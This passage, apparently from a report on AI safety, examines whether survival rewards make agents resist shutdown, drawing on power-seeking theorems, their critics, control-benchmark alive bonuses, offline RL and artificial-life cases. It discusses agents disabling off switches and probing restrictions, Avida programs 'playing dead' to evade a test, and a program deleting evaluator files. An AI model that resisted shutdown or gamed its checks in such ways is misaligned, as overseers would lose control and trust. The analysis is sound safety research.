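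Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They apply it to the video game Pac-Man, in which a player caught by a ghost stays on a "game over" screen permanently. For most reward functions, the best long-run policy avoids dying immediately, even though most of those functions look nothing like the game's actual score. They conclude that such agents would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could.

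The theorem applies to optimal policies in environments with a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe. Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to hold more widely, but note that trained policies are rarely optimal in complex environments. "Most" also means most rearrangements of the rewards, with each counted equally, although designers don't choose reward functions at random.

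### What the critics dispute

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that counting the rearrangements of an agent's rewards that favour avoiding shutdown doesn't show how dangerous the agent is. An agent that assigns its highest reward to shutdown acts on the rewards it has, even if most rearrangements of them would make it avoid shutdown. He compares it to a person who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values this person places on the two outcomes would make them rob her, but that doesn't mean they were close to being a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of possible crimes produces many more rearrangements that favour crime without making the person any more dangerous.

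He makes a related point with a thought experiment called Dreamland, which replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. If that is right, adding a Dreamland is an easy way to make agents harmless. Objecting that a sensible agent would value Dreamland little more than shutdown means conceding that counting states is a poor guide to what agents will pursue.

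Thorstad also distinguishes three claims: that surviving or gaining power may help with many goals, that many agents may therefore pursue survival or power, and that they may pursue it so far that they permanently disempower humanity. He agrees that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An argument for catastrophe needs the third claim, and he thinks the leading arguments, including Turner's, don't establish it.

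Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, tests the thesis by asking what a rational agent would do if its desires were chosen at random. He finds that the agent would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, for example, and towards keeping its present desires. But he concludes that randomly chosen desires don't make the agent more likely than not to promote its own survival. Thorstad infers from this that arguments about dangerous power-seeking need substantive assumptions about what the agents want.

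Other philosophers question different steps. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin points out that the argument depends on what it means for an action to "promote" a goal, and examines whether existing accounts of promotion can support it. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) argues that an agent can be instrumentally rational without preserving its goals.

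### Why these criticisms miss a survival reward

All these criticisms concern the step from an unspecified goal to self-preservation. A survival reward makes that step unnecessary, because the designer assigns 1 point to every state in which the agent is running and 0 to shutdown. Nobody has to guess at the agent's rewards or count rearrangements. Thorstad and Gallow ask for a substantive assumption about what the agent wants, and a survival reward provides one if the agent learns to want what it is rewarded for.

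The other objections also no longer apply when survival is the objective. It is easy to say what promotes survival when each extra step adds a point. Whether rational agents must preserve their goals doesn't matter for an agent rewarded per step, because it earns the point even if its goals have changed. Ring and Orseau's survival agent has the goal of preserving its code, which also preserves any goals written into that code.

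A survival reward also changes the Dreamland case, because an agent rewarded only for running has no objection to counting sheep forever. It would enter Dreamland if its risk of shutdown were no higher there than outside, and it would refuse if people could easily unplug Dreamland. Since the agent is indifferent to almost everything except how long it can keep running, it could be easy to satisfy but hard to dissuade from protecting its power supply.

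Thorstad's last distinction still applies. An agent can have a strong incentive to disable a switch without having any reason to disempower humanity. To argue that it has such a reason, someone would have to show why disabling the switch isn't enough. The calculation gives some support for this when horizons are long. At γ = 0.999, a shutdown risk of just 1 in 10,000 per step still reduces the agent's possible 1,000 points by 91. The agent would therefore gain from removing even rare threats, including the possibility that people later install a new switch. But attacking people could easily create a much bigger threat than it removed. Whether the agent would gain from an attack depends on how powerful it is compared with the people who could stop it, which the reward function doesn't determine.

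### What the agent has to know and be able to do

The calculation gives the best policy for an agent that knows its odds and can act on them. An agent that plans ahead needs some representation of the switch, or at least of the events that lead to shutdown, so it won't protect a cable unless it knows that the cable matters.

Surviving can mislead an agent about its risk of being shut down. Martin, Everitt and Hutter show that AIXI becomes more confident that it is safe each time it survives a risk, because it never observes its own death. Suppose a simpler agent starts out thinking it equally likely that its operator will never switch it off and that the operator does so with probability 0.01 at each step. After surviving 100 steps, it should lower its probability that the risk exists from 50 to 27 per cent, and after 500 steps, to below 1 per cent. It would then expect to gain almost nothing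 from disabling the switch, even if the risk was real.

The agent gains this false confidence only about risks it has taken. In Martin, Everitt and Hutter's example, an agent that knows jumping off a cliff may kill it, and so never jumps, gets no evidence that jumping is safe. Similarly, an agent that always avoided provoking its operator could keep believing that provocation would lead to shutdown. A language model that has read about off switches doesn't need personal experience of them to know about them.

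An agent trained by trial and error over many episodes can learn to disable its off switch without having any belief about the switch, as long as it sometimes tries disabling it and earns more when it does. Policy gradient, a standard training rule, makes actions more likely when they lead to higher returns. If a policy covers the off button at the start of an episode with probability q and otherwise leaves it alone, the average push towards covering it is proportional to q(1 − q) times the extra return from doing so.

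With the gain of about 50 points at γ = 0.99, the push is about 0.5 if the agent covers the button in one episode in a hundred, 0.00005 if it does so in one in a million, and zero if it never does. A large incentive can therefore have no effect on an agent that never tries the action it rewards. A simulated walker that moves its joints at random is unlikely to find a way to disable its simulator's reset function. An agent that can write code and has read about disabling monitoring software might try it much sooner.

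The agent also needs a way to resist shutdown. If none of its available actions can change p, the best survival policy and the best policy without a switch may be the same. Restricting permissions works by removing actions that could change p, but the incentive remains, so this protects people only as long as the restrictions hold. The earlier figures on risk suggest that a long-horizon agent would test the restrictions even with a small chance of success.

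Finally, the learning rule has to treat shutdown as a termination. If the programmer labels it a truncation instead, the calculated gain disappears from the training signal, though the agent could still learn to avoid shutdown for other reasons.

### Whether the agent wants what training rewarded

Even if all of this holds, the trained agent may not pursue reward. Alex Turner, who was first author on *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, argues in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that people misread the role of reward when they describe it as something the agent is trying to get. In policy gradient training, reward determines how strongly an update reinforces whatever computations produced the agent's recent actions. The resulting network doesn't have to represent reward or aim for it.

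A simulated robot that earns a point for every time step it stays upright might learn a set of reflexes for keeping its balance. These reflexes earn the survival reward very well but include no response to being switched off. If someone reached for the plug, the robot would keep balancing. An observer who knew only the reward function would wrongly predict that the robot would resist.

This is a serious objection to inferring an agent's goals from its reward function. It means the off-switch calculation can show only which behaviour the training would reinforce if the agent tried it, not whether a trained agent has survival as a goal or will resist a switch it never encountered in training.

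The objection has less force against behaviour that training has already reinforced. If an agent sometimes covers the button and therefore lasts longer, policy-gradient training will make it cover the button more often. The operator faces a covered button whether the agent values survival, values having the button covered, or has simply acquired the habit. Turner's argument is about what the agent is aiming at, but an agent can be dangerous without aiming at its reward.

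It also doesn't apply to agents that compute the reward function and search for actions that maximise it, because reward is their target by design. AIXI works like this, and so do planners of the kind Hernández Cerezo and Duran Ballester describe. A system that learned its reflexes by reinforcement but also used such a planner would fall in between.

The harder cases are agents whose learned goals are related to survival but not the same as it. Thorstad describes an agent that was trained to open chests with keys and learned to value the keys themselves. In a later environment full of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. An agent trained to survive might likewise learn to value a full battery, a high bank balance or the absence of error messages. Only some of these goals would lead it to resist shutdown. An agent that values a full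 battery, for example, might not object to being switched off while charging.

Thorstad thinks such mistakes become rarer as systems grow more capable and train in a wider range of environments. He adds that current language models can explain why hoarding keys would be a mistake. This is reassuring for most rewards, since a system that understands what its designers meant is less likely to pursue a distorted version of it, but it is much less reassuring for a survival reward. If training covers many threats, and staying running is the only behaviour rewarded in all of them, survival itself is the goal that best fits the rewards. Better generalisation would make the agent more likely to recognise an off switch as another threat.

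A capable language model might instead infer that its designers wanted it to survive only while it was useful to them, and so accept shutdown. But this would happen only if the model gave weight to what its designers wanted, and a reward for running time does not encourage that. If one version of the model deferred to its operator and stopped, while another found a reason to continue, the survival reward would favour the one that continued.

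## Experiments with alive bonuses in control benchmarks

Since the 1980s, engineers have rewarded simulated machines for not falling over. Control benchmarks, the standard tasks researchers use to compare learning algorithms, therefore provide the longest record of how these algorithms respond in practice to a survival reward. In these tasks, staying alive means staying upright, and there is no operator who can switch the agent off.

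### Why simulated walkers earn points for not falling

Cart-pole is one of the oldest tasks still in use. The learner pushes a cart left or right along a short track to balance a pole hinged to its top. In 1983, Andrew Barto, Richard Sutton and Charles Anderson gave their learner −1 when the pole fell or the cart ran out of track, and 0 the rest of the time. The version in today's Gymnasium library instead gives 1 point for every step until failure. Both rewards favour lasting longer. Because balancing is the whole task, the survival reward doesn't compete with any other goal.

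A walking robot must also move forward. Designers usually end the episode when the robot falls, to avoid wasting simulation time on a robot lying on the floor. Ending the episode early causes trouble if the reward penalizes effort. Suppose an untrained robot earns 0.1 points per time step for moving forward and loses 0.3 for thrashing its joints. It loses a net 0.2 points per time step, so it scores highest by falling over at once.

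By 2015, researchers training a simulated biped were adding a constant 0.2 points to the reward at each step, so that the robot wouldn't learn to escape penalties by falling and ending the episode early. For a four-legged robot, they added 0.05. They left the constant out when they trained a biped to get up off the floor, even though the reward for that task could never rise above zero. Falling didn't end the episode in that task, so the robot had no quick way to escape the penalties.

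The same device is built into four popular tasks that run in the MuJoCo physics simulator: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d, the four-legged Ant and the Humanoid. The Farama Foundation's *Humanoid* documentation, part of the manual for Gymnasium, gives the reward for each step as

healthy reward + forward reward − control cost − contact cost.

The healthy reward is 5 points as long as the robot's torso is between 1 and 2 metres off the ground. The forward reward is 1.25 times the robot's speed in metres per second, so the robot would have to run at 4 metres per second to earn as much from moving as from not falling. The control cost penalises large torques and the contact cost penalises hard impacts. Even with all 17 motors at their limits, the control cost is less than 0.3 points. An episode terminates when the torso leaves the healthy range, and Gymnasium truncates it after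 1,000 steps, or 15 seconds of simulated time. These are the defaults in the task's fifth version, so the bonus is still in use.

Hopper's bonus is smaller. In the source code for the version in MushroomRL, another library, the robot by default gets 1 point per step for being healthy, plus its forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort. According to the Farama Foundation's documentation for Hopper, the robot counts as fallen if its height drops to 0.7 metres or its torso tilts by 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees).

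Designers can change these limits. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* advises users who load their own robot into the Ant task to choose a healthy height range that suits it. In its example, the four-legged robot ANYmal counts as healthy between 0.48 and 0.68 metres. So "healthy" is a label for certain postures, and the robot's motors and controller work just as well in other postures.

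### When standing still pays too well

A humanoid that stands still for a whole episode earns 5 points for each of 1,000 steps, or 5,000 points, minus a small penalty for effort. Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, point out that this makes it unreliable to compare algorithms by how many episodes each needs to reach a threshold score, a common method. Earlier comparisons had used thresholds of 2,500 and 5,280 points. A humanoid can reach 2,500 by standing still for half an episode. With today's weights, and ignoring penalties, it can reach 5,280 by shuffling forward at 0.22 metres per second. Mania and colleagues used 6,000, which requires an average of 0.8 metres per second, a slow walk.

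Mania and colleagues trained policies with a random search, which makes small random changes to a policy, runs the changed versions and shifts the policy towards the changes that scored better. With the bonus in the reward, the search found policies that made the robots stand still for a thousand steps. They explain that a robot has to risk falling to discover how to walk, and that the bonus discourages policies that fall early. They therefore subtracted the bonus during training and restored it only for the final evaluation. Their best humanoid policies then averaged more than 11,500 points, the highest score reported at the time. Since the bonus can supply at most 5,000 points, the rest must have come from moving.

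Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, varied the size of the bonus. They trained a two-legged robot in PyBullet, a different simulator, with a bonus of 0, 1 or 5 points per timestep, ten times at each setting. They then tested every policy without the bonus, so that robots couldn't score points just for staying up. The default bonus of 1 gave clearly the best results. Robots trained with no bonus fell forward, and those trained with a bonus of 5 balanced in place and never took a step.

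A simple calculation shows how a large bonus can trap a learner. Suppose walking earns 1 point a step on top of the bonus. A skilled walker never falls, while a beginner has a 0.5 per cent chance of falling on each step. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the returns are:

| Bonus per step | Standing still | Walking as a beginner | Walking skilfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 67 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 134 | 200 |
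| 5 | 500 | 401 | 600 |

A survival reward can keep an agent from learning a task even when the best policy would both survive and do the task. Here, skilful walking is the best policy at every bonus. But with a bonus of 5, a robot that has learned to stand would lose 99 points by starting to walk badly, so an algorithm that improves its policy in small steps may never learn to walk well. In the earlier example of the robot that never delivered its parcel, by contrast, waiting was the best policy.

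Removing the bonus improved results for Mania and colleagues but worsened them for Reda and colleagues. Their simulators and algorithms differed, so it is hard to say why. Mania and colleagues suspect that designers added the bonus for policies that choose their actions partly at random, because random movements keep knocking a robot off balance. Their own policies had no such randomness. Reda and colleagues used an algorithm that adds random noise to the robot's actions during training, which may be why their robot needed the bonus. They caution that they tested only one algorithm, on fairly simple robots.

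How easily a robot can stand also affects whether it learns to walk or just collects the survival bonus. In another experiment, Reda and colleagues let the policy choose target angles for the joints instead of torques. A robot could then hold a pose by keeping its targets constant, so the robots quickly learned to stand and collect the bonus, and some got stuck doing only that. The problem was worst for the two-legged walker. They fixed it by starting the walker's early training from a wider variety of poses, then returning to the normal starting pose once it had learned a basic gait. The reward stayed the same throughout, so the size of the bonus alone doesn't determine whether a robot gets stuck standing.

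### Agents that linger and agents that quit

Imitation learning gives a cleaner test of survival rewards because researchers can flip the sign of the reward by changing one formula. In generative adversarial imitation learning, a network called the discriminator learns to distinguish an expert's actions from the learner's. The learner earns reward for actions that the discriminator classifies as the expert's.

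The discriminator assigns a probability D that an action is the expert's. Some researchers use the reward −log(1 − D), which is always positive, and others use log D, which is always negative. Both rise as the learner becomes more like the expert, but they create opposite incentives about ending the episode. The learner gets zero after the episode ends, which is worse than any positive reward and better than any negative one.

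*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the problem with a task that has only a start, a midpoint and a goal. The expert goes from the start to the midpoint to the goal. The learner could instead go back from the midpoint to the start once before continuing to the goal. With the positive reward and γ = 0.99, the paper's values give a return of about 0.77 for the expert's route and about 1.06 for the detour. The detour's return is higher because the learner collects the reward for the first step twice, while the step back, which the expert never took, earns nothing.

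They also tried removing the imitation. They gave the agent no demonstrations and fixed D at 0.5, so it received the same positive reward on every step whatever it did, which made survival its only objective. On Hopper, the agent still scored around 1,000 points by the task's normal reward, about a third of the expert's score and more than an agent that learned by directly copying the expert. However, a hopper that simply stayed upright for 1,000 steps would also score about 1,000. The result therefore shows that a standard algorithm can learn to avoid falling when it is rewarded only for surviving, but not that the agent learned to hop.

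The positive reward failed when the task was to finish quickly. Kostrikov and colleagues used 600 human demonstrations to train a simulated robot arm to reach a block or push one block next to another. With the positive reward, the arm did not learn the demonstrated behavior at all. It learned quickly when they also let the discriminator assign a reward to the state after the episode ends. If the experts always finish, finishing becomes part of the behavior to imitate, and the agent no longer loses reward by ending the episode.

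Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, tested the sign of the reward in five small grid worlds:

- Empty: walk to a goal square.
- DoorKey: fetch a key, unlock a door and reach the goal behind it.
- GoToDoor: open the red door. There are four doors, and opening any of them ends the episode.
- RedBlueDoors: open the red door and then the blue one. Opening the blue door ends the episode, whether or not the red one is open.
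- DistShift: cross a room to a goal without touching the lava, which also ends the episode.

They trained the agents on 1,000 expert runs and compared a positive reward, a negative reward and a "neutral" reward, log D − log(1 − D), which can have either sign. They also tried constant rewards, fixing D at 0.5 and using no demonstrations. Each figure in the table is the percentage of 60 test runs in which the agent completed the task.

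| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, learned | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Positive, constant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Negative, learned | 100 | 100 | 93 | 83 | 85 |
| Negative, constant | 100 | 25 | 38 | 0 | 65 |
| Neutral, learned | 100 | 100 | 97 | 91 | 97 |

Agents with the learned positive reward ran until the time limit in all five worlds. They had plenty of demonstrations of how to reach the goal, but reaching it would have ended their reward. Jena and colleagues calculate that, with an ideal discriminator, looping yields more reward than finishing whenever the discount factor is above about 0.62. Most training uses values close to 1, so almost any such agent would have an incentive to keep looping.

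Agents with a constant negative reward had the opposite problem and tried to end the episode as quickly as possible. In GoToDoor they headed for the nearest door, which is red about a quarter of the time. Jena and colleagues accordingly report a success rate of 25 per cent in their text, although they give 38 per cent in their table. In RedBlueDoors the quickest way to end the episode is to open the blue door immediately, which would explain why these agents never succeeded. Martin, Everitt and Hutter's suggestion to use negative rewards as a safety device could run into the same problem.

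Of all the benchmark results, the lingering agents come closest to shutdown resistance. They could have ended the episode by reaching the goal, as their designers wanted, but they stayed away from it because they got more reward by continuing. A humanoid that avoids falling is doing part of its task, whereas these agents avoided finishing theirs. However, nobody tried to end the episode for them, and they had no way to stop anyone from doing so.

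### When a clock ends the episode

A time limit resembles an off switch more than a fall does, because it comes from outside the robot and stops it however well it is doing. An agent that can't see the clock may attribute the ending to something else. Pardo and colleagues describe an agent that stays in its starting position for a whole episode of T steps. In its experience, each step there has a 1/T chance of ending the episode. If it always moves away instead, the same position appears to carry no risk, even though only the clock ends the episode in both cases.

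The agent mentioned earlier that stood still to collect its alive bonus was a Hopper agent whose input didn't include the time remaining in the episode. Pardo and colleagues had set its discount factor to 1, which made its training very unstable. The bonus was therefore only part of the problem, though it did make standing still a rewarding fallback.

An agent that can observe how much time remains may take more risks as the end of an episode approaches. Pardo and colleagues built a task in which a car is stuck in a slow queue, nine places from its exit. Staying in the queue gives the car a 50 per cent chance of moving forward one place. Overtaking gives it an 80 per cent chance of moving forward but a 10 per cent chance of crashing, which ends the episode. The car earns 1 point for reaching the exit and nothing otherwise.

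Suppose the car is one place from the exit. With one step left, it should overtake, which gives it an 80 per cent chance of reaching the exit, compared with 50 per cent if it stays in the queue. With two steps left, it should stay in the queue first and overtake only if the queue doesn't move. This gives it a 90 per cent chance, compared with 88 per cent if it overtakes immediately. Pardo and colleagues found that an agent with a clock learned to adjust its overtaking to the time and distance left, while agents without one learned various fixed strategies that were worse.

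The threat of a crash deters the car only while it has enough time left to lose. Likewise, if an agent knows when its operator plans to switch it off and would lose everything then anyway, the threat of switching it off earlier influences it less and less as that time approaches. None of Pardo and colleagues' agents could stop or slow the clock, however, so their experiments don't show whether an agent would try.

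Designers can also remove the loss, which penalises agents for being stopped, by labelling the time limit a truncation. Reda and colleagues used a different algorithm from Pardo and colleagues and confirmed that training this way made agents better at their task. It helped most with the four-legged Ant and with HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner whose episodes never end in a fall, because these robots reached the time limit more often.

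### A survival instinct with no bonus

An agent can learn to stay upright even if nobody rewards it for that. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) studied agents that learn only from a fixed set of recordings. They replaced the rewards in the recordings with zeros, random numbers or the true rewards multiplied by −1. None of these replacements rewards staying upright, yet many of the hopping robots trained on them fell less often than the robots in the recordings, and some outscored hopping robots trained on the true rewards.

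Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms and traced the effect to two causes. One is pessimism. An agent that learns only from recordings can't check what would happen in situations they don't cover, which is why many algorithms for training such agents assume the worst about those situations. An agent trained this way therefore tries to stay for as long as possible in situations that the recordings cover.

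The other cause is in the data. Hopper recordings stop when the robot falls, so the longest ones show robots that kept their balance. An agent that tries to stay in situations the recordings cover has to avoid falling, because they show nothing after a fall. Li and colleagues removed the final transitions, in which the robot fell, before training with the wrong rewards, so the agents had no labelled falls to learn from.

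HalfCheetah is a useful comparison because every recording lasts exactly 1,000 steps. Agents trained there on the wrong rewards generally did no better than agents that copied the recordings. The effect was also weaker for hoppers and walkers trained on a varied mixture of recordings, because there were many ways to stay within the data and most weren't good walking. Li and colleagues conclude that large, diverse datasets can make an agent depend more on having the right reward.

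This "survival instinct" need not make an agent keep running. In some robot-arm tasks, Li and colleagues labelled successful recordings as ending in a state that lasts forever, while unsuccessful ones ran out after 500 steps. Some agents then learned to finish the task from the wrong rewards, because finishing was the safest way to stay within the data. Kostrikov and colleagues' arm had avoided finishing because it expected no reward afterwards. In both cases, how the agent treated finishing depended on how the designers represented what came next.

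Li and colleagues see this as a possible safety tool. If people stop a robot whenever it is about to do something dangerous, the recordings will break off at those moments, and a pessimistic agent will learn to avoid them. The agent could learn to avoid the dangerous behaviour, as the people want, but it might also learn to avoid whatever else comes before an interruption, such as a person reaching for the controls. Nobody interrupted the robots in Li and colleagues' experiments, so it remains unclear which of these an agent would learn. The experiments do show that designers can't rule out survival-seeking behaviour just by leaving survival out of the reward.

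### From falling over to an off switch

These experiments confirm one assumption behind the off-switch calculation. Ordinary learning algorithms learn to avoid endings that cut off positive reward, even with limited training and far from perfect policies. This can hurt their performance on the task, and in Jena and colleagues' grid worlds they failed at it completely.

The agents could not have learned anything about being switched off by a person. The Humanoid policy receives 348 numbers describing the positions, speeds, masses and forces of the robot's own body, which by default exclude the robot's position on the floor. Its only actions are 17 torques. If an experimenter stopped the simulation in mid-stride, the policy could not predict this from its inputs or prevent it with any torque.

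A fall also gives the learner far more useful feedback than a shutdown would. Robots fall constantly in early training, usually after a visible loss of balance, and small changes in movement can delay the fall by a few steps, so the feedback is frequent and gradual. A robot that almost never disabled its off switch by chance would get hardly any feedback from doing so. Skill at balancing is therefore a poor guide to whether a robot would learn to resist shutdown.

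## Artificial life and robots that had to keep themselves going

Simulated walkers learn to stay upright because someone designed the task so that falling ends the episode. Researchers in artificial life, who study lifelike behaviour in programs and robots, have built systems that do little except keep themselves going. Some of these systems have no reward, and only the programs that leave copies of themselves last. In others, the designer builds in a need, such as recharging a battery, and either wires the machine to meet it or rewards the machine for doing so.

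### Programs that compete for memory

In most simulated evolution, the simulator scores each candidate and copies the best ones. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, a simulated computer that uses no score. Its programs copy themselves and compete for processor time, which represents energy, and for memory, which represents living space.

Thomas Ray, a biologist, wrote the first program by hand. It is 80 instructions long and does nothing except reproduce:

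1. It searches memory for the patterns that mark its own beginning and end, and subtracts one address from the other to get its length.
2. It reserves a free block of memory of that length.
3. It copies itself into the block, one instruction at a time.
4. It executes a "divide" instruction, which gives the copy a processor of its own.
5. It goes back to step 2.

The memory holds 60,000 instructions. When about 375 programs have filled 80 per cent of it, a part of the operating system called the reaper starts removing them. New programs join the bottom of a queue, and the reaper always removes the one at the top. A program generally moves up a place when it executes an instruction that fails, and down a place when it succeeds at either of two instructions that are hard to get right. Faulty programs therefore die sooner, but every program becomes more likely to die as it ages.

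Tierra is also designed to make copying errors, flipping one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. Between 3 and 8 per cent of the first program's copies therefore contain an error. Most errors are harmful, but a few produce a program that copies itself faster or more reliably, and its descendants spread.

Selection in Tierra favours programs that copy themselves, and living longer helps only if a program uses the time to reproduce. Once the memory was full, most programs reproduced just once before the reaper removed them, so lines of descent lasted longer than individual programs.

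Ray expected programs to evolve to use less processor time, and they did, but much of the evolution consisted of programs exploiting each other. This began with a mutation that flipped a single bit. The first program marks its copying routine with the pattern 1100 and its end with 1110. If a mutation changes the 1100 to 1110, the program measures its length only as far as the copying routine, gets 45 instructions instead of 80, and produces a short offspring with no copying routine.

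This offspring can't reproduce on its own. However, Tierra stops programs from overwriting each other but lets them read and run each other's code. When the short program searches for a copying routine, the search continues into nearby memory and finds a neighbour's. The short program is a parasite that uses this routine to copy itself, and it has 44 per cent less code to copy than its host. Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions of a run.

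Other programs then evolved immunity to the parasites, and a new parasite, 51 instructions long, evolved that got around it. Ray also found hyper-parasites. When a parasite runs a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine keeps control and overwrites the parasite's record of its own location and length with the hyper-parasite's, so the parasite's processor makes copies of the hyper-parasite from then on. Hyper-parasites drove the parasites extinct. The hyper-parasites' descendants came to depend on similar neighbours to reproduce, and 27-instruction cheaters then evolved that sat between these neighbours and captured control as it passed from one to another.

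Parasites could exploit their hosts only up to a point. When hosts became scarce, the parasites' searches failed, which moved the parasites up the reaper's queue, and they died off until the hosts recovered. Parasites could also preserve variety. Ray started one community with hosts of 20 different sizes, and only eight sizes were left at the end. When he added a parasite and ran it again for a similar time, 16 sizes remained, counting the parasite's.

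Selection for programs that left copies didn't protect the population as a whole either. Two communities died out after their programs had grown about ten times longer while the error rate stayed the same. At one error per 1,000 instructions, an 80-instruction program copies itself perfectly 92 per cent of the time, but a 1,000-instruction program does so only 37 per cent. Ray suspects that eventually no program could reliably produce working offspring.

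Tierra is strong evidence that selection by persistence can lead programs to take resources from each other without anyone planning it. It is weaker evidence about shutdown. The reaper is the closest thing in Tierra to an operator who can shut programs down, and a program could last longer under it by making fewer errors. No instruction lets a program change the reaper's rules, so the experiment couldn't have produced one that did. Ray quotes the theorist Peter Cariani's warning that devices that evolve their own criteria for success wouldn't be useful for people's purposes, because those criteria might diverge from ours.

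### Creatures that learn what to want

Tierra's programs don't learn during their lives. Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, asked whether individuals could learn when natural selection was the only feedback. Each simulated creature inherits two neural networks. One rates the creature's current situation and doesn't change during its life. The other chooses actions, and learning adjusts it to favour those that led to better ratings.

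Nobody specifies what the ratings should favour. Creatures learn to do what their ratings reward, so those whose ratings happen to reward finding food will probably leave more offspring than those whose ratings reward approaching predators. Ackley and Littman found that populations that both learned and evolved were more successful at surviving to the end of the simulation than populations that did only one.

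Selection favours creatures that survive and reproduce, but each creature learns from the ratings it inherits, which might be high for being near plants. It could then keep seeking plants even where that was dangerous, much as Thorstad's agent kept collecting keys. So an agent descended from survivors won't necessarily value its own survival.

Larry Yaeger's Polyworld added bodies, vision and predators. *Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior* describes a flat world in which creatures use small neural networks to move, eat, mate and fight. A large simulation had about 300 creatures with up to 200 neurons each, and the average creature lived about 500 time steps.

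In Polyworld, everything a creature does uses energy, including the activity of its neurons. It can regain energy by eating food that grows around it or by killing another creature and eating the carcass. Each creature has two energy stores, health and food value. Both fall as it acts, but an attack drains only health, so a victim can die while its body is still worth eating. Health is also an input to the creature's network, so creatures can evolve to behave differently when hungry than when well fed. The controllers in Shkolnikov's Petri dish had no input indicating how long they had left.

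In Polyworld, randomly generated creatures usually can't keep a population going. Until they can, the simulation maintains a minimum population, partly by breeding the creatures that score highest for eating, mating, moving, living out their lifespan and having energy left when they die. Once births alone sustain the population, the scoring stops and there is, in Yaeger's words, "no fitness function except survival". Some runs reach this point with their first creatures, and others never reach it. Survival alone may give too little feedback to get a population started, just as a reward for disabling an off switch has no effect on an agent that never tries to disable it.

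In a widely repeated story about Polyworld, creatures lived by eating their young. Giving birth in that version used none of the parents' energy, so a creature could stay in one place, mate, kill and eat the offspring, and end up with more energy than it started with. Selection favoured this behaviour because it let creatures keep their energy up while reproducing.

The design Yaeger describes closes the loophole. Each parent gives the newborn a share of its own energy, and a gene sets the size of the share. If two parents give 20 units each, their offspring starts with 40, so eating it at once returns at most what they gave, and they have also spent energy on mating and fighting. The cannibals were exploiting a mistake in how energy was counted. Designers of a self-maintenance objective face the same problem, because the agent can ignore any loss they fail to count.

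### What happens when the experimenter removes the winners

Stories like this used to circulate mostly by word of mouth. For *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), Lehman, Clune and colleagues asked researchers for first-hand accounts, received 90 and published the best 32, with the people who submitted them as co-authors. These accounts are good evidence that such things can happen, but because they were chosen for being the best stories, they don't show how often.

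One of the anecdotes, about a system called Avida, comes closer to shutdown resistance than anything in Tierra or Polyworld. In Avida, which was inspired by Tierra, programs that perform certain computing tasks run faster and so copy themselves faster. Charles Ofria, one of Avida's creators, was studying how populations cope with high mutation rates, and he wanted to stop them from also evolving to copy themselves faster. He set Avida to pause at every mutation, measure how fast the mutant copied itself in a separate test environment, and delete it if it was faster than its parent.

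Copying speeds stayed constant at first, as Ofria expected, and then began to rise. He found that he had been giving the programs the same inputs in every test, and that some programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs. They appeared harmless in the test, returned to the main population and copied themselves quickly there. Lehman and colleagues describe this as "playing dead" in front of a predator.

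Ofria then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the main environment. This helped, but speeds kept rising because programs now performed the useful tasks only some of the time. If a program performs a task with probability q, it passes the test with probability 1 − q and then benefits from the task a fraction q of the time. In this simple model, its expected benefit is proportional to q(1 − q), which is highest when the program performs the task half the time.

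Ofria solved the problem by tracking copying speeds along each line of descent in the main environment and deleting any program that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors. This removed the separate test, which programs had been able to recognise or pass by luck.

In effect, selection had favoured programs that copied themselves fast wherever Ofria wasn't measuring. The programs didn't need to represent Ofria, the test or their own deletion. A mutation only had to tie copying to the right inputs for the rule to spare that program and delete its competitors. This fits a literal definition of shutdown resistance, since the programs' behaviour made the person in charge less likely to remove them. However, they evaded his rule and had no way to disable it.

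In another anecdote, a program did interfere with the test itself. Researchers were using evolution to repair faulty software, and they scored each candidate by comparing its output with the correct output, stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave perfect marks to that program and all its competitors. Selection favoured high scores, not survival as such, but the case shows that random variation can produce a program that tampers with its evaluator if the program can access it.

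Lehman and colleagues also report that selection can favour programs that are hard to change. When researchers evolve programs by mutating them and swapping parts between them, the programs tend to fill up with code that does nothing. Random changes to a program are usually harmful, but changes to this useless code are not. If a program with 100 instructions that matter gains 900 that do nothing, nine out of ten changes become harmless. Its offspring are no better at the task, but more of them work as well as their parent did.

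In a related case, researchers let the mutation rate evolve, expecting better results, and the programs evolved to stop mutating. This helped in the short run but prevented improvement in the long run. Ring and Orseau's survival agent had to protect its code because their definition of survival required it. In this case nobody had defined survival, yet selection still favoured programs that resisted modification. If a developer kept whichever agents lasted longest through many rounds of updates, the survivors might be the ones that updates changed least.

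### Robots that look for a charger

Designers can also build the need into a machine directly. In Bristol in the late 1940s, the neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter built small wheeled robots that he called tortoises. Each had a light sensor, a touch sensor and a circuit with two vacuum tubes. With a full battery, a tortoise drove towards moderate light and turned away from bright light. As the battery ran down, the circuit became less sensitive, and the tortoise stopped turning away from bright light. Walter put a bright lamp in the hutch that held the charger, so a tortoise with a low battery would drive in and recharge until the lamp repelled it again.

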